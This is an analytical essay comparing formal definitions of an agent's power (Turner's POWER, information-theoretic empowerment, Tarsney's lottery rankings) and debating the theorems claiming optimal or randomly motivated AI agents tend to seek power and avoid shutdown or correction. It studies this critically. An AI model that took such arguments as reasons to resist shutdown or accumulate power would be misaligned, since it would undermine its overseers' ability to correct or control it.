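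This is the objection that habryka raised after Turner's 2020 talk. Turner and colleagues answer it by considering each distribution together with all its rearrangements. Suppose an agent must choose between shutdown and a room with two lasting corners, and that the three states have rewards of 3, 2 and 1 in some order. There are six possible orders. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of them, and one of the corners gets it in the other four. So if somebody proposes a goal that favours shutdown, rearranging its rewards gives four goals that favour the room and only two, including the original, that favour shutdown. Turner and colleagues say that one state has at least as much POWER as another "for most distributions" if, whatever distribution one starts from, the rearrangements that give the first state more POWER than the second are at least as numerous as those that give it less.

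They prove that this happens whenever one state offers a copy of the options that another state offers, and possibly more. An *option* here is a record of how much discounted time the agent would spend in each state under some policy. From the lower left corner, the agent can either stay put or alternate between the left corners. If we swap each left corner with the matching right corner, these two options become staying in the lower right corner and alternating between the right corners. An agent in the right room can do both, and can also move to the upper right corner and stay there.

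The proof uses the same swap. If a distribution gives the left room more POWER, exchanging the rewards of the two rooms produces a distribution that gives the right room more. Different distributions remain different after the swap, so at least as many distributions must favour the right room as the left. In a comment on *Alex Turner’s Research, Comprehensive Information Gathering*, a blog post that summarises this work, Turner explained that the results about POWER cover bounded distributions to ensure that the average exists. Similar results about which action is more often optimal cover every distribution.

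On the AXRP podcast, Turner gave an everyday example. Before a trip to the grocery store, you can call a friend to ask for a lift or to tell him you hate him. If you insult him, you lose the lift but keep your other options. Asking for the lift preserves a copy of each of those options and adds more, so it leads to more POWER for most distributions over goals.

This is a real improvement on choosing one distribution and hoping that nobody objects. It still leaves several things unsettled.

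Turner and colleagues count every rearrangement equally. They concede in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some rearrangements than others, and later note that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) imagines an agent that can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. If the four acts have different moral values, helping ranks highest in only six of the twenty-four ways to rearrange those values. But this doesn't show that a moderately decent agent is likely to do one of the other three.

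The vote also ranks positions without measuring how far apart they are. With uniform rewards, two lasting states score 2/3 and one scores 1/2, a ratio of four to three. Suppose instead that each state has a 1% chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth 0. Then one lasting state scores 0.01 and two score 0.0199, almost twice as much. Both distributions treat all states alike, so we can't determine which ratio is right by rearranging the rewards.

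The theorem doesn't even rank every pair of positions, because it requires an exact copy. A slightly different transition probability in one room can make it inapplicable. Turner told AXRP that he suspected a weaker version of the conclusion would still hold after such a tiny change. The comparisons also hold only in pairs. Most distributions give shutdown less POWER than the left room, and most give the left room less than the right room, but these need not be the same distributions.

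Finally, the result depends on what the modeller counts as a state. Some agents care only about their average reward in the long run, which depends on where they end up. Turner and colleagues prove that such agents tend to avoid any one ending when there are others. In Pac-Man, being eaten at once leads to one final screen, while staying alive leads to thousands of others, so most reward functions favour staying alive. On AXRP, the host, Daniel Filan, asked what would happen if the game showed the same blank "game over" screen however the player died. Turner said that these agents would then not necessarily tend to stay alive.

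Adding detail to the states causes the opposite problem. In an online discussion, a critic asked Turner to imagine a student who writes about everything she does in a blog that nobody reads. If the modeller includes the blog in the state, every sequence of actions leads to a different state. If she also has the same number of actions available at every point, and every state has an independent random reward, then all her possible positions at a given time have equal POWER, so enrolling at a university gives her no more POWER than dropping out. Turner replied that this is a strange way to model a student, and that people should check whether their conclusions hold under plausible models. The critic answered that a model that included every atom would have the same problem without being contrived. Thorstad's Dreamland gets its high score in much the same way.

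Dealing with both problems requires deciding which differences between states an agent might care about. That decision is much like choosing a distribution of goals, and the theorem assumes it has already been made.

### Means the agent cannot find

POWER counts anybody as having the power to win a lottery, because buying the winning ticket is one of the policies open to them. Turner and colleagues admit that this doesn't amount to a power to win lotteries. Suppose a shop sells a thousand scratch cards, one of which wins. Which card wins is part of the present state, and a policy can be any rule from states to actions, so "buy the winning card" is a policy. For anybody who wants the prize, the optimal value is therefore the value of a certain win, while a real customer has one chance in a thousand. (If a machine picked the winner at random after the sale, the problem would disappear, because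 no policy could do better than chance.) The woman in front of the locked safe and Mara, when the lever is hidden in her cellar, are in the same position as the customer.

An appendix to the paper gives a bounded version of POWER. Instead of the optimal policy, it uses whichever policy a function called *pol* picks for each goal and discount rate. Roughly speaking, *pol* picks the best one that the agent knows about. The bounded score is the average of (1 − γ) × V, where V is now the value this policy achieves from the next state onwards. If *pol* always returns an optimal policy, the bounded score equals the original POWER.

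To show the difference, the appendix describes an agent with an enormous number of possible actions, a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. Half of them take it to the left and half to the right. On the left, half of the actions lead to one final state and half to another. On the right, a single action leads to a third final state, a single action leads to a fourth, and all the rest lead to a fifth. The agent learns by trying things out, so it soon discovers three of the final states and will almost certainly never find the other two. With uniform rewards and a perfectly patient agent, its score at the start goes through three stages:

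| What the agent knows | What its policy achieves | Bounded POWER |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it acts at random | An average final state | 1/2 |
| How to reach three of the final states | The best of three | 3/4 |
| Everything | The best of five | 5/6 |

At the middle stage, the bounded version also changes which direction gives the agent more power. The original formula gives 2/3 for the two final states on the left and 3/4 for the three on the right. But the agent knows how to reach only one of the three on the right, so its bounded score there is 1/2, and going left gives it more power. This seems correct, as does the result that the agent can gain power by learning, without moving.

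An agent that acts at random scores 1/2 even when it can reach five final states, the same as an agent that has shut down. Neither can make its goal affect where it ends up, so the score is again due to luck.

The bounded version is harder to calculate, however. The original POWER requires only a map and a distribution of goals, while the bounded version also requires a model of the agent's mind that includes what the agent would do under every goal in the distribution. Watching a carpenter work can show us something about how well she pursues the goals she has, but very little about how well she would pursue a very different goal, such as running a smuggling ring.

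Someone must also decide which policies the agent "knows about". Suppose the combination to the safe is on a slip of paper in the desk. If *pol* returns only plans whose every step the woman already knows, she can't open the safe, but she can if it also returns "search the desk, then open the safe". If it can return "spend forty years studying locks", she can open nearly any safe, and the bounded score moves back towards the original one. The function *pol* gives the formula a place for the plans a person could find, but we can't learn how to list those plans from the appendix, because its agent is too simple.

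### When more POWER is a detour

In the paper's terms, an action seeks POWER if it leads on average to states with more POWER than the alternative does. Another appendix proves that the best policies don't always seek POWER. In its example, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, but the first is optimal for only a third of reward functions and the second for two-thirds.

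The following map gives the same figures. A very patient traveller can go to an inn or straight to a crossroads. At the inn, she can stay for good or take a one-way road to the crossroads. From the crossroads she must go on to one of two towns, and she can stay for good in either. At the inn she still has three places to choose from, so her POWER is 3/4. At the crossroads she has two, so it is 2/3. The inn is her favourite of the three places one time in three. Otherwise her favourite is a town, and stopping at the inn would only delay her by a day.

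In an AXRP interview, Turner gave the example of somebody who can teleport anywhere on Earth except one spot. She could take an extra step to upgrade the teleporter so that it reaches that spot too. The upgrade would give her slightly more POWER, but for nearly every destination it is better to leave at once. An action can therefore lead to more POWER and still be best for fewer goals, because POWER depends on how well she can achieve each goal, not just on how many goals the action is best for.

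More POWER does go with better prospects when the agent makes a choice it can't reverse. If the two options lead to separate sets of outcomes, and one set contains a copy of the other, then for most distributions over goals the option with the larger set gives the agent more POWER and is also more often the best choice for an agent that cares about its long-run average reward. Turner and colleagues think such choices are reasonably common where actions are irreversible, and their main example is shutdown. Turner told AXRP that some researchers who had taken it for granted that agents seek power became suspicious of his model when it produced exceptions.

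The exceptions also count against treating POWER as a precise version of Carlsmith's definition. If power is whatever tends to be useful to many agents with many different aims, the traveller should have more of it at the crossroads, since going straight there suits two-thirds of her possible goals. But POWER is higher at the inn, which seems to fit ordinary speech better. A traveller who can still go anywhere has more power over where she ends up than one who has already ruled out a place, even if most travellers would be happy to rule it out.

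### One goal or many

A real agent has its own goals, and it is not obvious why other goals drawn at random should matter. One version of this objection is about behaviour, and another is about what power is.

Thorstad challenges the version about behaviour. An agent on the paper's map that values shutdown at 3, the left corners at 2 and the right corners at 1 will shut itself down. Swapping the values of shutdown and a right corner gives an agent that goes right, but the original agent acts on its own values, not on rearrangements of them. Thorstad thinks the most natural reading of the theorem is that an agent with these values is lucky to have them, because slightly different training could easily have given it others. In the 2024 paper, Thorstad objects that this reading assumes designers have very little control over which values they produce.

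In reply to the critic who proposed the blog, Turner said that the theory already deals with agents that each have a single objective and doesn't assume any built-in desire for power. The average represents what an observer who doesn't know the agent's objective should expect. This answers the complaint that the theory misdescribes agents. But the average doesn't help anyone who already knows the agent's goal, as Thorstad says, and it is only as good as the observer's guess about which goals are likely.

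The critic's main objection, though, was that POWER doesn't match the ordinary notion of power. He used an example from Rohin Shah, one of Turner's co-authors. A school-leaver can go straight to college, which nearly all careers require, or take a gap year, which keeps open a few careers that college would rule out. If she is patient enough, the gap year gives her more POWER. But paying tuition fees doesn't normally make people less powerful, even though they can no longer choose not to pay.

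Turner answered that it depends on how she values time. Suppose that there are a hundred careers, that 99 of them require a year of college, and that every year and every career has an independent uniform reward. In college, her POWER is 99/100. In the gap year she can still choose any of the hundred careers, but all except one require a year of college first. If γ is 0.9 per year, her POWER in the gap year is only about 0.94. To get the counterintuitive result that she has more POWER in the gap year, she would have to be implausibly patient, discounting the future by less than about one part in five thousand per year, and even then the difference would be tiny.

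The objection that only the agent's actual goal matters can't be right. If it were, Mara would have complete power over a gate that had rusted open, because she wants it open. People also count options toward a person's power that the person would certainly never take, such as the loyal woman's option to betray her friend. They don't seem to count the careers that the student gives up when she pays her fees. The difference may be that the woman's option matters to her friend, whereas hardly anyone cares whether the student could still have chosen another career. If so, a good average would give more weight to goals that matter to other people, and treating all states alike will not achieve that.

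### What Turner thinks now

Turner has become much less confident about using these results for prediction, though at first he was extending them. In a 2021 AXRP interview, he said the paper by itself shouldn't much change anybody's view of real-world AI risk, because it concerns optimal policies and agents that can observe everything. But he also thought very few real-world objectives would avoid very bad outcomes if an AI maximised them competently. In the abstract of his doctoral dissertation, Turner (2022) wrote that his theorems suggest an intelligent agent would very probably resist correction, since most of its possible goals conflict with ours.

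The same year, Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, dropped the assumption that agents act optimally. They found that the tendency to seek power depends instead on whether one can redirect a decision procedure towards different outcomes by changing some setting, such as its reward function. Agents that compare only a few randomly chosen plans, or settle for one that is good enough, can also be redirected this way. Turner and Tadepalli speculated that changing the reward used in training would change a trained agent's internal goals in a similar way. Thorstad replied that this claim goes well beyond what they had proved and needs its own argument.

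Turner himself came to doubt that link. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argued that agents trained with rewards don't in general try to get reward. Rewarding a robot for picking up trash strengthens whatever processes led it to notice and collect trash, but doesn't settle what the robot ends up wanting, if it wants anything. If that is right, counting reward functions is a poor way to predict which goals trained systems will have. According to a footnote in a later version of the original paper, which Longterm Wiki's *Turner et al. formal results* reproduces, reward functions describe a trained agent's goals only some of the time. They roughly do so, for example, in chess with a reward for winning.

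In October 2024, Turner wrote that he felt conflicted about this work. He was still proud of the mathematics and thought it captured meaningful concepts, but he sometimes fantasised about retracting *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* so that it would stop misleading people into thinking optimal policies are practically relevant to predicting whether trained systems will seek power. He has also conceded to an earlier critic that thinking about optimal policies was misguided, and that ignoring the criticism had made his work much less useful.

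Most of this concerns prediction. Calculating POWER requires only a list of things an agent might value, whether or not training would ever produce an agent that valued them. But the doubt about optimal policies also affects POWER as a measure, because V* is by definition what the best possible policy would achieve, and for a real AI system that could include guessing every password on the first try.

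## Measuring how far actions change what follows: empowerment

Calculating POWER requires choosing which goals to average over. Channel-capacity empowerment avoids that choice because it doesn't involve goals. It measures how much of the variation in an agent's actions shows up in what the agent later observes.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, looked for a single quantity that any organism could pursue to improve its chances of survival. A bacterium does better with more sugar around it, a chimpanzee with higher status, and a person with more money. They thought that sugar, status and money all bring more options. Counting the available actions is not a reliable way to measure options, because several actions may have the same result, and one action may have different results on different occasions. Klyubin and his co-authors therefore turned to information theory, the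 mathematics of sending messages.

### From actions to bits

Suppose Mara sets the sluice gate in the morning, and someone who sees only the gate in the evening tries to work out what she did. Uncertainty is measured in *bits*, and one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. The *mutual information* between her action and the evening observation is the average number of bits by which seeing the gate reduces uncertainty about the action. It depends on how often she makes each choice. If she opened the gate every morning, there would be no uncertainty to reduce. *Channel capacity* is the highest mutual information that any mix of choices could produce, so it doesn't depend on the mix she actually uses.

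Channel-capacity empowerment is the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its own later observation:

C_n(s) = max over p of I(A; O) = max over p of [H(O) − H(O | A)]

Here s is the starting state, A is a sequence of *n* actions, O is what the agent observes after the last action, and p sets how often the agent picks each sequence. I(A; O) is the mutual information, H(O) is the uncertainty about the observation, and H(O | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the actions are known.

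In a survey also called *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show that the formula becomes very simple when every action has one certain result. H(O | A) is then zero, so empowerment is the largest possible value of H(O), which is log₂ *k* when all *k* reachable results are equally likely. A gate that Mara can set either way gives her log₂ 2 = 1 bit, eight reachable results would give 3 bits, and a gate rusted in place gives 0. A hundred ways of shutting the gate count as one because they all have the same result.

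Now suppose that the gate does the opposite of what Mara intends 10% of the time. If she chooses each position equally often, H(O) is still 1 bit. But somebody who knows her choice is still slightly unsure of the result, and the remaining uncertainty is

−0.9 × log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits.

So Mara's score is about 0.53 bits. If the gate misfired half the time, her score would be zero. If it misfired every time, her score would be 1 bit again, because she could always get what she wanted by choosing the opposite.

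Losing almost half the score for one misfire in ten seems harsh. Whichever position Mara wants the gate in, she gets it nine times in ten, compared with five in ten if she left it to a coin, so she keeps four-fifths of the advantage a perfect gate would give her. The score falls further because capacity measures how much one could communicate reliably over many uses of a channel, and some of those uses must be spent correcting errors. That measure suits a telephone line better than it suits somebody who moves a gate once.

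### What speaks for it

Calculating empowerment requires only a list of actions, a description of what they lead to, and a choice of what to observe and when. It doesn't require specifying what the agent wants, and the same formula applies to a bacterium and a government.

Empowerment can still pick out positions that seem good to be in. In an early test that Salge and colleagues describe, an agent in a maze of 100 squares could stay put or move one square in any of four directions. Calculated over five moves, its empowerment ranged from 3.46 bits (11 reachable squares) in the most confined squares to 5.52 bits (46 reachable squares) in the best-connected ones. Squares with higher scores also tended to be closer on average to the rest of the maze, even though the calculation covered only five moves.

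Empowerment's scale has two advantages over that of POWER with uniform rewards. An agent with no influence scores 0 instead of 1/2. The scale also isn't compressed at the top, so increasing the number of outcomes an agent can bring about with certainty from a thousand to a million raises its score from about 10 bits to about 20.

Not needing goals is also useful to anyone designing an assistant for people whose goals it doesn't know. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) proposes training AI systems to increase a person's influence over the environment, and other researchers have estimated the measure for agents built on language models. (Potham and Harms mean something different when they write about an AI empowering its principals.)

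### Trivial and momentous choices

If Mara can switch her porch lamp on or off, she has 1 bit of control over it, the same as she has over the gate, even though the gate decides whether the valley has a harvest. With two lamps and no gate, she would score 2 bits and, by this measure, have twice as much power as the keeper of the water supply. Klyubin and his co-authors were aware of this feature, and note that if an animal living in total darkness could produce a flash visible to its own eyes, a process that maximised the measure would preserve both the eyes and the flash, whether or not the flash was useful.

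*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows what this could mean for an AI assistant. A person has three moves and one of four goals, and the assistant must choose between two interfaces. One lets her reach any of the goals, while the other blocks all four but gives her seven switches that do nothing useful.

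With the useful interface, she can reach any one of the four goals on any of the three moves, or none. That makes 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. With the board, she can flip one of the seven switches or leave them alone on each move, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 histories, or 9 bits. An assistant that maximised her channel-capacity empowerment would give her the board, and she would never reach any goal. Adding switches or moves can make the gap arbitrarily large. Counting only final positions still favours the board, which can end up in 64 settings (6 bits), while the useful interface can end up in only five (2.3 bits).

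A designer could leave the switches out of the observation O, and the board would then score zero. But choosing what to observe brings goals back in, just as choosing the states does for POWER. Even with a well-chosen observation, the measure can't count one difference as more important than another.

Relying on what the agent observes causes problems too. Klyubin and his co-authors imagine a neurosurgeon who notices that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. If the patient never perceives any result, this ability adds nothing to the patient's empowerment. That may be reasonable for a quantity meant to guide an animal, but it is wrong for power. A minister whose decree ruins a province has power over it, even if she never hears what happened there. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues avoid this problem by using the complete state of the world instead of the agent's senses, but their measure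 then counts many trivial differences. As they point out, people care whether a room is clean, not where each particle of dust is.

They also compared measures in 1,000 random environments where every outcome was a possible goal, which ruled out trivial cases. One measure was channel-capacity empowerment, and another was based on a version of Heitzig and Potham's formula that adds up a person's chances of reaching each goal without squaring them. Their results imply that these two measures still rank about a fifth of all pairs of positions in opposite orders. So triviality is not the only source of disagreement, and another is probably that the measures treat unreliable actions differently.

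A low score does give some information about goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that a person who can reliably reach any of several mutually exclusive goals must have a certain minimum score. The minimum is 2 bits for four goals and complete reliability, and 0.53 bits for two goals that she reaches nine times in ten, which is the same as the score for Mara's unreliable gate. A score near zero is therefore good evidence that somebody can't choose between separate goals, but a high score is no evidence that she can reach any goal she cares about.

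### How far ahead to look

Somebody also has to choose *n*, the number of actions before the observation, and the choice affects the score. Two prisoners in identical cells, one of whom will be released tomorrow, have the same score over the next hour but very different scores over the next month. Salge and colleagues make a similar point about their maze. When *n* is 1, an agent in a tiny room scores as high as an agent in an open field, provided the walls are at least one step away.

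Looking further ahead helps only up to a point. With enough moves, the agent in the maze can reach any square from any other, so every square scores log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits and the measure no longer distinguishes good positions from bad ones. The same happens if the agent can perceive and remember everything it has done, since every sequence of actions then leads to a different observation. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because beings who know everything and can do anything have no reason to prefer one position to another.

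An appendix by Turner and colleagues gives two further counterexamples. One is a state whose score depends on whether *n* is odd or even. Suppose a ferry pilot can sail from port to either of two islands and must return to port after each visit. After one trip she could be on either island, so she scores 1 bit. After two trips she is back in port whatever she chose, so she scores 0. The score keeps alternating between 1 and 0 however many trips ahead one looks, although her control over where she goes is the same throughout.

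Their other example has two states that score the same at every horizon, although one gives the agent more control. Suppose two diners each have a starter and a main course. The first can have either soup followed by fish or salad followed by lamb. The second can combine either starter with either main course. Considering each course separately, each diner has two possible dishes, so both score 1 bit for each course. But the second diner can choose among four meals, and the first between only two. POWER ranks the second diner higher when all the dishes have independent rewards from the same distribution.

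### Measuring whole paths

Turner and colleagues suggest that considering everything that happens along the way might repair the measure. Klyubin and his co-authors had already mentioned in 2005 that a whole sequence of observations could replace the final one. With this change, the diners score 1 bit and 2 bits, as they should. The ferry pilot gains 1 bit each time she leaves port. Her total grows without limit as *n* increases, but her average settles at half a bit per trip.

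Another defect is that the original formula assumes the agent chooses all its actions in advance and carries them out without responding to what it observes. Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, imagine a robot on a narrow bridge in gusts of wind. Most fixed sequences of steps end in the water, so the robot's score falls as it starts to cross. If it always moved towards a higher score, it would never reach the open ground on the other side. When each step can depend on what the robot has observed so far, the score rises steadily across the bridge. Without wind, the two methods give the same score.

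However, their formula measures how well the actions and the intermediate observations together predict the final observation, and they acknowledge that this includes the effects of chance. Suppose the wind sets the position of Mara's gate at noon, and the gate then jams until evening. She controls nothing, but she scores 1 bit because the gate's position at noon perfectly predicts its position in the evening.

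*Directed information* avoids this by counting, at each step, only what the actions so far reveal about the next observation beyond what earlier observations already reveal. Mara's actions add nothing at noon or in the evening, so her score is 0. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, credit this version to Capdepuy and extend it to any period of action and any period of observation. It could measure, for example, how far somebody's actions this week affect what happens next year. It is the best of these repairs, but somebody still has to choose the periods, and it doesn't solve the problem of trivial outcomes. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues used directed information over whole histories when they calculated 9 bits for the useless board.

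### Unused power, luck and unknown means

The measure correctly includes unused power. It is a maximum over everything Mara might do, so she keeps her 1 bit even if she leaves the gate alone all year.

Empowerment also doesn't count luck as power. If the gate has rusted open, Mara scores 0, even though she has what she wants. She also scores 0 if the wind opens and shuts the gate at random, because only variety that she causes adds to her score. Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. At one end of the row, the lever does nothing and the light goes on or off by chance. At the other end, the mouse controls the light completely, and empowerment is highest there.

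Empowerment is harder to apply to means the agent doesn't know about. In the standard calculation, the maximum covers every possible action, so Mara gets 1 bit for the lever hidden in her cellar, and the woman in front of the safe gets 1 bit for a combination she doesn't know. But Salge and colleagues describe a version for an agent that can't tell which state the world is in. It averages each action's results over every state that is possible as far as the agent knows, then calculates the capacity. If there are a thousand equally likely combinations, any one she tries has a 0.1% chance of opening the safe, and her score is about 0.0005 bits. If she has time to try fifty, it is about 0.03 bits. These scores fit the ordinary judgment that she has only a little power over the safe.

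Abel and colleagues instead take the maximum over a limited set of ways of behaving. The modeller can leave out whatever is beyond the agent's body, memory or computing power. Deciding what belongs in the set is easier than specifying the function *pol* for the bounded version of POWER, because the modeller only has to list what the agent could do, whatever its goals.

But a measure that leaves out goals also can't represent somebody who knows her options but is wrong about which action leads to which outcome. Suppose a mechanic has secretly reversed Mara's lever, so it always does the opposite of what she expects. Her actions still completely determine the gate's position, so she still scores 1 bit, but she gets the wrong result every time until she notices. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues mention a similar case from Reddy, Levine and Dragan: randomly rearranging the keys of an interface doesn't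 change how much information the user's commands carry into the next state, so an assistant that judged its work by that number would have no reason to put the keys back.

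## Ranking positions by the options they offer

POWER and channel-capacity empowerment both score an agent's position, and the score depends on choices such as which goals to average over or how far ahead to look. Tarsney compares positions without scoring them, and counts one as giving an agent more power than another if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of things. In the clearest case, the agent could do everything it could have done from the other position, and more. This comparison requires no choice of goals, but it leaves many pairs of positions unranked.

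### Lotteries on a triangle

Tarsney describes a position as a decision tree, which sets out every choice the agent may face and every chance event that may occur from then until a final outcome. Tarsney calls a policy for the whole tree a strategy. Each strategy results in a *lottery*, which assigns a probability to each outcome. The agent's power depends only on the set of lotteries it can get. The agent can also toss a coin to choose between strategies, so this set includes any mixture of these lotteries.

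Suppose the people of Mara's valley choose a water warden by drawing from a hat that holds one slip each for Lena, Omar and Piet. Every lottery over these three candidates can be drawn as a point in a triangle. One candidate is certain to win at each corner, while at the midpoint of a side two candidates have a 1/2 chance each and the third has none. If Mara has no influence over the draw, the only lottery available to her is the point in the middle of the triangle, where each candidate has a 1/3 chance.

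If Mara may add one slip with a name of her choice, she can raise any one person's chance to 1/2 and leave the others with 1/4 each. By mixing these options, she can get any lottery in a small triangle around the middle. If she may add seven slips, she can raise any one person's chance to 8/10, and her triangle is much larger.

Tarsney defines four relations between positions:

- *Inclusion*: one position's set of lotteries contains the other's, and something more. Being able to appoint either Lena or Omar is better in this sense than being able to appoint only Lena.
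- *Interiority*: the smaller set lies inside the larger one without touching its boundary, so the agent has gained influence in every direction. Adding seven slips is better in this sense than adding one. Being able to appoint Omar as well as Lena is not, because it does nothing for anyone who wants Piet.
- *Relabelled inclusion*: the larger set would contain the smaller one if we swapped some of the outcomes. A choice between Omar and Piet doesn't include Lena, but it does if Lena and Omar trade places.
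- *Relabelled interiority*: the same swap is allowed, but the smaller set must then lie strictly inside the larger one.

### What a random agent would choose

To find out whether agents tend to seek power in any of these senses, Tarsney considers a *random agent*. It maximises expected utility, and its utility function comes from a random process that treats all outcomes alike, so any assignment of utilities is as likely as the same utilities in a different order. The process doesn't rule out any utility function, except that the agent almost certainly cares about something. Tarsney's results hold for every process that meets these conditions.

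| Relation | Which position a random agent chooses |
|---|---|
| Inclusion | More likely than not, the one with more power |
| Interiority | Almost certainly the one with more power |
| Relabelled inclusion | At least as likely the one with more power as the other |
| Relabelled interiority | More likely than not, the one with more power |

Suppose the agent's liking for each candidate is an independent random number between 0 and 1. Half of all agents prefer Omar to Lena, so they choose the position that lets them appoint either candidate over the one that lets them appoint only Lena. The other half gain nothing from the extra option and choose between the positions by tossing a coin. Three-quarters of agents therefore choose the position with more power.

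Interiority gives a stronger result because an agent that can shift the odds slightly in any direction can always shift them towards something it likes more. An agent that cares only about getting Lena has an expected utility of 0.5 if it can add one slip and 0.8 if it can add seven. To be able to add seven slips instead of one, it would accept a risk of up to 37.5% of losing Lena altogether. An agent that is equally happy with Lena or Omar but wants to avoid Piet has expected utilities of 0.75 and 0.9, so it would accept a risk of up to one in six of ending up with Piet. Tarsney shows that every agent that cares about something would accept such a risk if it is small enough.

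Relabelling weakens the results. One of Tarsney's examples can be restated using a hat with six slips. In the first position, the hat holds three slips for Lena, two for Omar and one for Piet, and Mara can't change it. In the second, she can choose between a hat with two for Lena, three for Omar and one for Piet, and a hat with one for Lena, four for Omar and one for Piet. Swapping Lena and Omar turns the fixed hat into one of the two she can choose, so relabelled inclusion ranks the second position higher. But random agents split evenly between the positions, because those who prefer Lena to Omar take the first and those who prefer Omar take the second. The extra hat doesn't change this split, since it is useful only to people who would choose the second position without it.

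Relabelled interiority rules this out by requiring extra options in every direction. Suppose the fixed hat holds six slips for Lena and two each for Omar and Piet. The alternative is a choice among three hats, whose slips for Lena, Omar and Piet number (1, 8, 1), (4, 5, 1) and (1, 5, 4). Some people who prefer Lena to Omar now choose the alternative, either to raise Piet's chances or to lower them. If likings are independent and random, about 62% of agents choose it.

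### Useful by definition

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects that some definitions make it trivially true that power is useful. One such definition is the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without any downside. Birthday candles without any downside are useful in the same sense, but that is no reason to expect superintelligent AIs to use them. Gallow adds that if power means having more options, it isn't always useful, because more options take longer to consider and may make other people resentful.

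Tarsney replies that the definition Gallow attacks depends on the agent's own ends, whereas inclusion and interiority don't. Tarsney admits that the theorems about inclusion and interiority are easy to prove, but thinks they are still informative. They show that agents will give up something for power, and they cover several more specific things that people expect AIs to want.

Survival is one of these. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and if it survives it can usually get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing. Free information is another. If the woman in front of the safe may first read the slip of paper in the desk, she can open the safe for certain, and she can still ignore the slip and guess. Reading it can only add to her set of lotteries. (Before she reads it, she has very little power over the safe in Tarsney's model too, provided the decision tree treats the unknown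 combination as a matter of chance.)

The reply answers the charge that the theorems are empty, but Gallow's second argument is harder to answer. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many things, but Gallow isn't likely to try to become one because of the time it would take. In Tarsney's terms, every outcome of pursuing the fortune includes those years of work. The lotteries open to someone who pursues a fortune therefore don't include the ones open to someone who doesn't. Tarsney concedes that most choices, and perhaps all, close off something, so real options will rarely if ever satisfy inclusion or interiority. The theorems are nearly certain because they leave out the tradeoffs that make real decisions hard.

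How often the relations apply also depends on how finely one describes the outcomes. Gallow argues that agents may care about what they do as well as what results. For example, an AI that wants to calculate digits of π may not want to take time off to seize resources. If each outcome includes a record of the action that led to it, then two different actions never share an outcome, and neither set of lotteries can contain the other. The interiority relations don't apply either, with or without relabelling, because they require the more powerful position to leave every outcome possible. That leaves relabelled inclusion, which guarantees only that a random agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the other.

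Gallow finds that agents with random desires tend to make choices that leave them more choices later, but denies that this amounts to seeking power in any natural sense. In one example, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same decision again if it survives. If the agent picks a complete plan at the start and sticks to it, it is much more likely to play than to take the safe option, because most possible plans begin with playing.

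Thorstad makes a related point about agents with several goals. Showing that power would help an AI with many of its goals doesn't show that it would pursue power even if doing so set back the others. The AI would also have to regard disempowering humanity as an acceptable sacrifice. In Tarsney's model, this depends on how the AI's utility function scores outcomes in which people have lost control. There is no particular reason to expect a randomly generated function to score them badly, but Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random.

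### No complete ranking

A definition would be more useful if it ranked every pair of positions and still predicted which one agents would choose, but Tarsney proves that this is impossible without knowing more about the agents' goals.

Suppose Mara may either remove one slip from the original hat or add two slips naming the same candidate. If she removes a slip, the other two candidates each have a 1/2 chance. If she adds two, her chosen candidate has a 3/5 chance and the others have 1/5 each.

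| What the agent wants | Removing a slip | Adding two slips |
|---|---|---|
| To avoid one candidate, and is happy with either of the others | 1 | 4/5 |
| To get one candidate, and dislikes the others equally | 1/2 | 3/5 |

If nearly all agents are like those in the top row, nearly all will choose to remove a slip, and if nearly all are like those in the bottom row, nearly all will choose to add two. In both populations, each of the three candidates can be equally likely to be the one an agent singles out. A definition that ranks removing a slip higher will therefore be wrong about the second population, and one that ranks adding two higher will be wrong about the first. A definition that ranks them equally will be wrong about both, because neither population splits evenly.

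An agent's choice between the two depends on how much she likes the middle candidate. Suppose Mara gives her favourite candidate a utility of 1, her least favourite 0, and the one in between *m*. Removing the least favourite is worth (1 + *m*)/2 to her, and adding two slips for her favourite is worth 3/5 + *m*/5, so removing a slip is better if *m* is more than 1/3. If likings are independent and uniform, this is true for two-thirds of agents, but random agents' likings need not follow that distribution.

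Tarsney describes the two kinds of agent as easy and hard to please. Easy-to-please agents find most outcomes nearly perfect and want protection from the few bad ones, while hard-to-please agents find most outcomes nearly worthless and want to make the few good ones more likely. These are different kinds of power, and which is greater depends on which kind of agent is judging. Ordinary judgment doesn't seem to settle the question either. Most people would probably want to know what the candidates are like before saying whether a veto over one of them is worth more than two extra slips.

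We can still give each position a number. Tarsney suggests finding the highest probability the agent could give each *event*, or set of outcomes, and averaging these probabilities over all events. Three outcomes make eight events: one with no outcomes, three with one, three with two, and one with all three.

| | Removing a slip | Adding two slips |
|---|---|---|
| No outcomes (1 event) | 0 | 0 |
| One outcome (3 events) | 1/2 each | 3/5 each |
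| Two outcomes (3 events) | 1 each | 4/5 each |
| All outcomes (1 event) | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0.6875 | 0.65 |

This measure ranks removing a slip above adding two. Tarsney thinks it corresponds at least roughly to the intuitive notion of power, and in some ways it does. Somebody with no influence always scores 0.5, however favourable the fixed odds are, and somebody who can appoint the warden outright scores 0.875. If we subtract the 0.5, removing a slip gives half as much power as appointing the warden, and adding two slips gives two-fifths as much.

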